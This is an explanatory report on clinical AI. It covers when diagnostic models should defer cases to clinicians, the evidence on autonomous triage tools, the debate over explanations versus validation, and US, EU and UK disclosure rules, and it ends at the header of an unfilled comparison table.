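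A better rule is to defer a case when the clinician is more likely than the model to be right. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and clinicians get such cases right 60% of the time, the software keeps the case even though the model is unsure. If the figures are 90% and 98%, it defers the case to the clinician.

Developers can set a simple threshold using the model's scores and the true diagnoses of past patients. For the better rule, they also need a clinician's diagnosis of each patient, made without the model's help.

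### Two thresholds for mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested deferral on past mammograms from the German screening programme. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, whose tool the PRAIM study later tested in live screening. As in PRAIM, two thresholds divide the examinations by score. Here, though, the software itself classifies examinations below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious (the "safety net"), and a radiologist decides the rest.

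In the main configuration, the researchers set the lower threshold to keep 97% of cancers above it and the upper threshold to keep 98% of normal examinations below it. They then tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
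| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, main configuration | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, set to limit false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone did worse than a radiologist, but in the main configuration the two together did better than either alone. This was possible because the AI outperformed radiologists on the examinations where it was confident.

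The 2.6-point gain in sensitivity is a net figure. A lower threshold set at 97% sensitivity dismisses about 3% of cancers, many of which a radiologist would have found. The safety net had to catch enough other cancers to more than offset that loss.

Screening had detected all the cancers in the study, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The results therefore show an improvement over a single radiologist, but they can't show whether deferral would find cancers that both readers missed.

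### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) applies the better rule in CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023, but the detailed figures here come from the preprint. CoDoC can be added to an existing diagnostic tool without retraining the tool. It learns when to defer from a tuning set, which must include the tool's score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each patient.

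Consider a range of scores at which the tool would report disease. Deferring changes the result only for patients whom the clinician would clear. Some are healthy, and deferral spares them a false alarm. Others have the disease, and deferral means that they go undetected. For these scores, CoDoC's rule amounts to deferring if

(1 − λ) × H > λ × D

H is the share of all healthy patients who score in this range and whom the clinician clears. D is the share of all patients with the disease who score in this range and whom the clinician wrongly clears. λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to sensitivity.

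Suppose H is 4% and D is 1%. With equal weights (λ = 0.5), the weighted values are 2% for H and 0.5% for D, so the tool defers because H's is larger. If missed disease matters much more and λ is 0.9, the values become 0.4% and 0.9%, so the tool keeps these cases. A matching rule covers scores at which the tool would report no disease.

Few patients fall within any narrow range of scores, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring ones. When tuning data were scarce, this worked better than a threshold search like the one Leibig and colleagues used. With plenty of data, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

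The table gives sensitivity followed by specificity.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, single reading | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, third tool | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, fifth tool | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

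The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. CoDoC would have cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth.

The US result is less certain. The sensitivities imply that the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the evaluation could easily have missed a modest loss in detection.

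The tuberculosis evaluation used chest radiographs from three screening centres in Dhaka and five commercial tools. CoDoC significantly improved specificity for three tools, by 1.7 to 5.0 points, but did not clearly help the two most accurate ones, which already did better than the radiologists. Even a deferral rule fitted directly to the test patients could hardly have improved on those two tools alone, because deferral helps little when clinicians are seldom right on the cases the model gets wrong.

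### When people know that the AI has deferred

Both studies simulated deferral using past readings. The radiologists had made those readings without knowing that software would later defer some of the cases to them. The calculations assume that the radiologists would have read the images the same way if they had known.

Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic decision, right or wrong. During live screening in PRAIM, however, radiologists rejected many of the safety-net alerts.

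In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether a message about deferral changes people's accuracy. They asked 198 online participants to look for animals in 80 wildlife photographs, all of which the AI had deferred. Each participant saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's prediction, and some with both.

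Participants were right on 58.4% of photographs when they saw no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. Seeing the AI's prediction made them less accurate overall. On photographs the AI had misclassified, accuracy was 41.9% with the prediction alone and 50.6% in the other conditions.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people concentrate harder. But participants did not know that the AI had deferred every photograph, so they may have assumed that the ones without a message were easy. The size of the effect may be different for doctors, who have different skills and a different task.

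Clinicians responded less favourably in the 2025 survey by Jabbour and colleagues. The researchers showed some clinicians wrong advice about patients with respiratory failure. They also tested a display that replaced this advice with "the model defers to you" but kept the advice on the patient's other possible diagnoses.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong advice | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
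| Unnecessary treatment, when none was needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when it was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice prevented the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong advice. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the diagnoses still on the screen may have drawn their attention. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat the heart failure and forget the pneumonia.

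Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 2 points among those who had. Practice may therefore help, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

The test also favored deferral, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. In practice, a tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

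*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) proposes a system that can decide a case itself, send it to a clinician with the AI's advice, or send it without that advice. Results from Bondi and colleagues support including the last option, since people did best when they knew the AI had deferred the case but did not see its prediction.

### Confident errors

In the worked example, the model makes 24 errors on the 800 cases it doesn't defer. Deferral can't correct these errors, because the model gave those answers high confidence and no clinician sees them. The errors may be concentrated in particular diseases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that deferral can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when a model looks well calibrated on average.

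Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, looked for such errors in a silent trial, in which a tool runs without affecting care. The tool analysed 63,083 radiographs at five NHS hospital sites and classified 12,422 as normal. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses among those 12,422, a rate of 0.25%, or one in 400. The researchers report a rate of 0.05% because they divide the misses by all the radiographs, but only those classified as normal would lose priority or go unread.

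ChestLink writes reports on normal chest radiographs without a radiologist and has had European approval since March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. In a Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, it flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal radiographs, a sensitivity of 99.1%. But 10 of the 130 radiographs it cleared, about 8%, were abnormal. Human review would not necessarily have caught these, because the original radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of only 72.3%.

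### A different mix of patients

A threshold that is safe in one group of patients may be unsafe in another. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes that decisions based on a model's probabilities shift when the mix of diseases changes. Suppose a screening programme clears patients with a score that means a 2% chance of cancer. In a clinic where the odds of cancer are ten times as high, the same score means a chance of about 17%, but a clinic using the same threshold would still clear those patients.

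Deferral also changes what clinicians see. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and software removes 630 normal mammograms, the remaining 370 could contain all six cancers, a rate of about 16 per 1,000. Readers tend to miss a larger share of cases when disease is rare, so the higher rate could make them more alert. But the remaining images would be harder on average, and trainees would see fewer ordinary images from which to learn what normal looks like. Researchers can't measure these effects by replaying old readings.

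### Prospective tests and products in use

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested automatic clearance on 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. If the AI tool Transpara rated a mammogram low-risk, the AI strategy treated it as normal without a reading. Two radiologists read the others with the tool's support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this strategy left two-thirds of examinations unread, found 15% more cancers than standard reading and recalled almost 15% more women.

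The additional cancers must have come from the third of examinations that the tool did not clear automatically, so the support given to radiologists may explain the gain. The trial did not compare the same support with and without automatic clearance. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* explains that every examination also had a standard double reading. No woman therefore depended on the tool alone, and the trial could count cancers that the tool dismissed but standard reading found.

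Some patients in England already receive decisions from an autonomous tool. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions that doctors have referred as possible cancers. In February 2025, the company announced European approval for DERM to make decisions without clinical oversight. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, has conditionally recommended DERM for three years while researchers collect more evidence, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Skin Analytics announced a roll-out across South East England in October 2026 (*NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks*). The company also sells a smartphone version that needs no second review by a clinician.

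Skin Analytics says in *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* that DERM is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer. If this is the share of cleared lesions that were harmless, it depends heavily on how common cancer is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lesions are cancers and a tool clears 500 lesions, including one cancer. Then 99.8% of the cleared lesions are harmless, but the tool has missed 2% of the cancers. A poster by the company's staff, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, gives sensitivities between 94.6% and 98.1% for different types of lesion.

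It is unclear who is responsible if an unreviewed decision is wrong. The manufacturer built the model, the hospital chose to use it, and no clinician examined the result. Hospitals can pay for a human check of DERM's decisions, which NICE says costs £8.20 per referral if NHS staff do it or £17 if the company's dermatologist does. Leibig and colleagues propose that software fill in normal reports for a radiologist to accept. This would make the radiologist responsible for each decision, but a radiologist who approves hundreds of such reports may stop checking them carefully.

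## Do doctors need explanations, or only proof that the tool works?

A hospital that lets a tool clear patients without review has to rely on the tool's track record, because no clinician checks the individual decisions. When a tool only advises, the doctor can also ask for an explanation of the advice. Researchers disagree about whether doctors need explanations or whether it is enough to validate the tool by testing its accuracy on new patients.

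### The case for validation

The philosopher Alex John London defended validation in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that the way lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories, meanwhile, have led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. His argument runs roughly as follows:

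1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody can explain if careful tests show that it works.
2. An opaque AI tool resembles such a treatment in the ways that matter.
3. Doctors may therefore use an opaque tool for a task if careful tests show that it does that task well.

London adds that choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand leads to missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests for some patients. He would still limit each tool to the tasks researchers had tested it on, compare it with usual care in trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

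Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) direct their criticism at local explanations, in an article on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, disagree with them but give the core of their argument:

1. An explanation of one result helps only if the doctor can judge whether it makes sense.
2. Doctors often can't judge this, and fall back on intuition.
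3. Such explanations therefore can't justify trusting the tool's advice about one patient.

Heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying how a model behaves in general.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a different argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), about explanations that software produces after the model has given its answer:

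1. The explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first.
2. The imitation is imperfect, since a perfect one would be the same as the original.
3. The reasons it gives may therefore not be the reasons for the original model's answer, and doctors who accept them have only "ersatz understanding".

They conclude that regulators should not make explanations a condition of approval, and should ask for more clinical trials, at least of higher-risk tools.

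This argument applies less well to some displays, such as Grad-CAM, which uses no second model. Like a simplified city map, an imperfect imitation can also be useful if users know where it is unreliable, but doctors reading one patient's result usually don't.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor is justified in believing a tool's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. They call this view computational reliabilism, and they count validation, expert knowledge and a history of successful use as evidence of reliability. Before acting on the result, they think, the doctor must also consider what is good for the patient.

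A tool can be reliable for patients in general but unreliable for some of them. It may be right for 95% of all patients but only 70% of those over 85, and a doctor treating an 88-year-old needs the second figure.

### When the patient is an exception

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, base part of their case for explanations on this problem:

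1. Even a well-validated tool is wrong about some patients.
2. Its average accuracy doesn't show which ones.
3. An explanation can reveal that the tool has gone wrong with a particular patient.
4. Doctors therefore need explanations as well as validation.

Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mainly with systematic errors, such as those caused by unrepresentative training data, and much less with random ones.

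Nobody in this debate claims that validated tools are infallible, so the argument depends on whether explanations look different when the advice is wrong. The difference has to be large to justify overruling a good tool. Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. Its explanation looks odd for 90 of those 900 patients (10%) and for 40 of the 100 it gets wrong (40%). A doctor who reversed the diagnosis whenever the explanation looked odd would correct 40 errors and create 90. Reversing this tool's diagnoses would reduce errors only if odd explanations were more than nine times as likely when the tool was wrong as when it was right.

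The same explanations could still be useful if the doctor responded to odd ones by ordering another test. Testing the 130 patients with odd explanations would give the doctor a chance to catch 40 of the 100 errors. But doctors would have to notice the oddity, and explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from wrong advice in either the JAMA trial, which used heatmaps, or the antidepressant experiment, which used lists of factors.

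Cinà and colleagues think that Ghassemi's criticism applies mostly to images. An entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning by itself, while a pixel does not. If the explanation shows that the model treated a worrying blood result as harmless, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the advice. The distinction is fair if the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its advice.

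### Models that doctors can read

Cynthia Rudin argues against using models that need separate explanations, because those explanations can be unreliable. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she recommends models simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds points for age and blood pressure. The screen then shows the actual calculation, so a doctor can see which factors it leaves out.

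Rudin doubts that simpler models are usually less accurate. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model she helped develop, which matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score. Babic and colleagues accept that simple models can do as well when the data consist of a few meaningful measurements, but they expect simple models to be less accurate with images and genetic sequences, where the model has to combine a huge number of inputs.

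*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) cites experimental evidence that people using a transparent model can be less likely to notice its errors, possibly because they have too much information to process.

Readable models have a clearer advantage before a hospital starts using them. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true of past patients because hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the score to decide who could go home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept them alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a readable model in which they could correct the effect of asthma.

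London replies that the model was right about who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. Developers should therefore test a tool on the exact decision it will support. That is sound advice, but reading the model revealed the problem before patients came to harm. The model would have passed an accuracy test on past records, and a trial might have revealed the problem only after harm had occurred.

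### Is an AI tool like a drug?

Babic and colleagues extend London's drug comparison to the doctors who prescribe the drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they can reasonably rely on its approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and on other experts' scrutiny.

Cinà and colleagues think the comparison between AI tools and unexplained drugs is misguided. They point out that medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different products. Their example is radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because the machines can fail in ways that users need to control. They add that doctors' acceptance of unexplained drugs doesn't make ignorance desirable.

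A more serious difference is that a drug's chemistry stays the same, while a model's performance can change when a hospital replaces a scanner, treats different patients or updates its software. Amann and colleagues (2020) describe a model that separated high-risk from lower-risk patients very well on X-rays from Mount Sinai hospital in New York. Its performance fell sharply elsewhere because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive-care patients.

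London notes that a drug's benefits can also vary, because patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in drug trials. But a doctor who prescribes an approved drug can at least assume that it is the same substance the researchers tested.

Defenders of validation can reply that monitoring is the remedy when a tool's performance changes, since an explanation doesn't measure accuracy. London's proposal includes regular audits as clinical conditions change.

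Monitoring works well if the hospital knows which patients to compare. Suppose a tool is right for 90% of a hospital's 1,000 patients a month. The hospital then buys a new scanner and uses it for 50 of them, and the tool is right for only 70% of those 50. Total correct answers fall from 900 to 890, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among the 50 patients scanned on the new machine, correct answers fall from an expected 45 to 35, which would almost never happen by chance.

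The hospital would think to check a new scanner, but some groups of patients for whom a model fails are less obvious. Explanations can help it decide where to look, as the COVID-19 heatmaps did when they highlighted the letters on radiographs. Monitoring also requires the true diagnoses, which may arrive months later. Explanations are therefore useful alongside monitoring but cannot adequately replace it.

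Explanations may also help developers avoid some clinical trials. Cinà and colleagues argue that trials are slow and expensive and that few drugs succeed in them, so developers should first use explanations to discard implausible models. This might reject some good models, because medical theories of what is plausible are sometimes wrong, as London's account of the history of mastectomy shows.

### Proof that the tool works in whose hands?

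An emergency call centre in Copenhagen uses a tool that is accurate but has not clearly improved its users' performance. It analyses live calls and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests unaided. According to the 2022 article by Amann and colleagues, the tool alone detected more of them, and detected them faster, in a study of past calls. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts rarely acted on them adequately and did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without alerts.

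Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers didn't trust the tool because it gave many false alarms and no reasons. They propose highlighting the words in the call that triggered the alert, but did not test this. Reducing false alarms might have helped just as much, though they are hard to avoid when cardiac arrests account for less than 1% of the calls.

The trial is evidence against a narrow version of the case for validation, which holds that a tool only needs to perform well on its own. It is consistent with the version that Babic and colleagues defend, because they want regulators to ask how a tool performs when its intended users work with it. By that standard, the alerts had not yet been shown to work, with or without an explanation.

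The 2022 article is also more cautious than the 2020 article, which called explainability a requirement. Its authors include Julia Amann, who led the earlier article, and Sara Gerke, who wrote with Babic. They recommend judging each system separately and oppose a law that would require explanations for all of them.

Jackson and colleagues' review of 45 studies, first posted as a preprint in September 2025, supports the emphasis on accuracy. Of the four commonly studied factors, the accuracy of the advice and clinicians' prior attitudes to AI had the most consistent effects. Wrong advice often lowered clinicians' performance. Clinicians with a negative view of AI were less likely to accept its advice, while those with more trust in technology agreed with it more often. Explanations and clinical expertise had mixed effects on performance.

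This doesn't prove that money spent on accuracy does more good than money spent on explanations. Wrong advice is bound to do some harm if clinicians follow advice at all, so a consistent effect is unsurprising. The explanations in the review also ranged from heatmaps to performance figures, and averaging across them could hide some that work.

For many tools, no one has studied whether doctors need explanations or only proof that the tool works. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study in which clinicians had thoroughly validated the explanations from SHAP or similar methods. Studies using these methods generally did not test whether the explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

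### Four purposes of an explanation

Much of the disagreement comes from the different jobs that people want explanations to do.

| Purpose | What would serve it | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Catching an error in one case | A display that looks different when the advice is wrong | Amann and colleagues (2020) and Cinà and colleagues are hopeful; Ghassemi and colleagues are not |
| Auditing a model before use | A readable model, or explanations of many cases followed by experiments | Rudin wants a readable model; Ghassemi, Babic and their colleagues accept explanations for studying models |
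| Informing a patient | An account of what the tool uses, what it aims at and how often it is wrong | Amann and colleagues (2020) stress this |
| Assigning responsibility | A record of what the tool advised and who acted on it | Amann and colleagues (2020) want explanations; Babic and colleagues doubt that they help |

London mainly asks whether doctors should use a tool at all. Evidence that the tool is accurate can answer that question, but explanations may still be useful for an audit. Similarly, a patient's right to information doesn't mean that a heatmap helps a radiologist.

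The need for patients' consent is only a limited reason to require explanations. Amann and colleagues (2020) say that a doctor should at least be able to tell the patient what goes into the tool, what comes out, and that it learned from examples. A doctor can do this even if the model is opaque. The paper compares consent to the tool's use with consent to an MRI scan, for which patients need to know the main principles and risks but not every detail.

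Advocates of explanations also want patients to be able to check whether a tool's recommendations fit their priorities. A model designed to maximize survival may recommend a treatment that a patient would refuse because they care more about relief from suffering. But the patient could learn what the model is designed to maximize from a plain statement, while a chart of the factors behind the recommendation might not show it. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

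Responsibility raises similar problems. Amann and colleagues (2020) warn that doctors may follow an opaque tool to avoid blame, because they can't justify overruling it. An explanation would give them something to cite when they disagree. However, Babic and colleagues think an after-the-fact explanation could confuse the investigation of a mistake, since it may not give the real cause. Modern systems often contain several opaque parts, and an investigator would have to combine a partial explanation of each.

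Babic and colleagues make one clear exception to their case against requiring explanations. If a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used a model of kidney damage to decide who got one, the researchers would choose a model designed to be understandable, even if it were somewhat less accurate. Patients who were refused a machine could then see the rule and argue that it was unfair, which they could not do with only an accuracy figure.

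## What must makers of medical AI disclose, and what do they disclose?

The main American and European rules mostly ask for documents that describe what a tool is for, what data its developers used and how well it performed. None requires a heatmap or a list of contributing factors, so regulators have not fully taken either side in the dispute over explanations. One of the American rules lapses on 28 December 2026, and the most detailed European requirements will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

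### The American exemption

The FDA oversees medical devices as well as drugs, and devices can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software. The agency sets out how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current text, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from 6 January. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

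1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

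Only the fourth criterion concerns explanations. A tool that fails the first criterion is not exempt even if it meets the fourth, so software that reads radiographs, mammograms, tissue slides or images of moles remains a device whatever explanation it shows. The fourth criterion matters for tools that work from health records, including language models that give advice based on a written case.

To meet it, the FDA recommends four kinds of information:

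- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including patient groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

Only the last must appear in the software's output. The maker can put the rest in the labelling, which a busy doctor may never read. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline. A list of factors might show this, but the guidance is not binding, and makers can choose another approach.

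The warning about missing data addresses a weakness of SHAP bars, which show only the inputs a model uses. Clinicians would have learned more from a statement that CORONET's COVID-19 score ignored recent chemotherapy than from the score's SHAP bars.

The legal test depends on what the maker intends the software to do. The maker does not have to show that clinicians catch more errors when they review the basis of a recommendation, although the FDA says some developers may need to test usability. The University of Michigan presented its biased-model trial as evidence against regulators' hope that clinicians could spot flawed reasoning. That trial used radiographs, which the exemption excludes. The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues used the kind of patient history that an exempt tool could analyse, and there too the list of factors did not protect clinicians from wrong advice.

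### Where the FDA draws the line

Software that gives a single specific instruction normally fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The FDA's examples show how a small change can bring a tool back under those rules.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA does, if the tool instead |
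|---|---|
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

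Two of these three changes make the decision more urgent. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when clinicians have no time to consider other information, so it does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion. According to National Law Review, the 2026 revision removed most of the language that made such software automatically fail the third criterion. Removing it may have little effect, because the software would still fail the fourth.

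The boundary is reasonable, but clinicians also over-rely on AI advice when they have time. In the tumour-content experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave up correct answers as often without a countdown as with one. Most of the other experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice had no countdown.

### Tools that remain devices

In January 2025, the FDA proposed more detailed recommendations for AI tools that do count as devices. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what makers should submit when they apply to sell a device, and how they should manage its risks from design through use. In July 2026, the FDA's website still marked it as a draft, "not for implementation". An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, which holds lower-priority guidance.

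The FDA is also considering what to ask of devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper for comment, announced in FDA (2026). The paper imposes no requirements, but National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* reports that future tests might examine whether a device explains uncertainty, recognises urgent situations and performs consistently across its intended patients. Such tests would fill a gap, since few experiments have measured whether displaying uncertainty helps clinicians catch errors.

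### The end of the American model card

A separate American rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies records software. Certification is voluntary, but some Medicare payments depend on it, and 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024.

Under a rule known as HTI-1, developers of certified software had until the end of 2024 to provide a set of facts about each predictive tool, often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them:

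- the tool's output, its intended use and the uses it is not suitable for
- descriptions of the training and test data
- whether it uses particular demographic data
- who developed it and who paid for it

The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

Users had to have access to a plain-language description, but a link was enough. Clinicians may rarely follow such links, just as radiologists in the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues rarely opened the optional bar chart.

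ONC proposed in December 2025 to abolish the model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives two reasons: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026. It drops many of ONC's other proposed cuts but still abolishes the model card. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes every requirement to provide the information in the card, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The old requirements remain in force until 28 December.

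A hospital can use a model card before buying a tool to check whether the developers tested it on patients similar to its own, though the card may do little for a doctor treating a patient. A lack of evidence that model cards improve diagnoses therefore doesn't show that they are useless for choosing a tool.

Developers may still have duties under FDA rules, anti-discrimination law and their contracts with hospitals, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Makers of tools that meet the FDA's exemption will have the fewest duties, because the FDA doesn't regulate these tools as devices and from 28 December ONC will no longer require a model card. For information about these tools, hospitals will then depend on their contracts and on the makers' wish to stay within the exemption.

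### Which European date applies to medical devices?

The European Union regulates medical devices under one set of laws and AI under another, the AI Act of 2024. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the main new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

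For medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI device is high-risk if the device laws require an outside body to assess it. Most AI devices need that assessment, including software for diagnostic imaging and decision support. Some simple devices that makers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk category.

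Annex III also lists a few health-care uses, including the triage of emergency patients. Under the Omnibus, the maker of a triage tool that is also a medical device must follow the assessment procedure for devices. The recital explaining this rule covers the procedure but not the date.

Many existing products may avoid the new requirements for longer. According to Cooley, a maker can keep selling a model it lawfully put on the market before the deadline, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital in 2029 could therefore buy two similar tools, with the AI Act's disclosure rules covering only the newer one.

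The rules could also change before 2028. Device makers wanted to follow only the device laws, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) complains that this was not granted. But the Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit parts of the AI Act where the device laws already give equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the device laws the main framework. Until one of these changes takes effect, makers have to prepare for both the AI Act and the device laws.

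### What the AI Act will ask for

Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires makers to give users instructions that cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give the tool's performance for particular groups of people. "Where applicable", they must describe the tool's ability to provide information that explains its output.

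These qualifications give makers considerable discretion over what to disclose. A maker whose tool produces no explanations could argue that it has nothing to describe. But the same article requires a tool to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. For a heatmap, that should at least mean telling radiologists that the colours mark the areas the model relied on but don't show what it detected there.

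Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since wrong advice still misled physicians who had been trained in AI in Qazi's first trial.

Both articles help the hospital and its staff. Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of the decision, but it covers only the uses in Annex III. A patient whose lung scan went through ordinary diagnostic software would usually have no claim under it. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) reads the Act too broadly, as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven medical recommendations in general.

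Europe's data-protection law can also support a patient's claim to an explanation, but Ankolekar points out that it protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Most clinical AI falls outside this description because a clinician formally makes the decision. Patients therefore have a weaker claim when a doctor is involved, even if the doctor just accepts the AI's answer. Their claim would be strongest for tools that clear patients without human review.

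A heatmap shows none of the information that Ankolekar suggests patients need: what the system recommends and with what confidence, where it is known to perform poorly, and what the alternatives are.

### Britain and the international principles

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its medicines regulator, the MHRA, treats AI tools with a medical purpose as medical devices. In June 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators recommend telling users about a device's intended use, its development, its performance and, when available, its logic.

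These build on ten principles from 2021, under which developers should focus on how well people and AI perform together and tell users how the model performs in relevant patient groups. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted a similar set in January 2025. Focusing on people and AI together fits the experimental evidence better than testing the software alone, but all of these principles are voluntary.

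### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Explanation of one output | Instructions and known limits | Data and performance by patient group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
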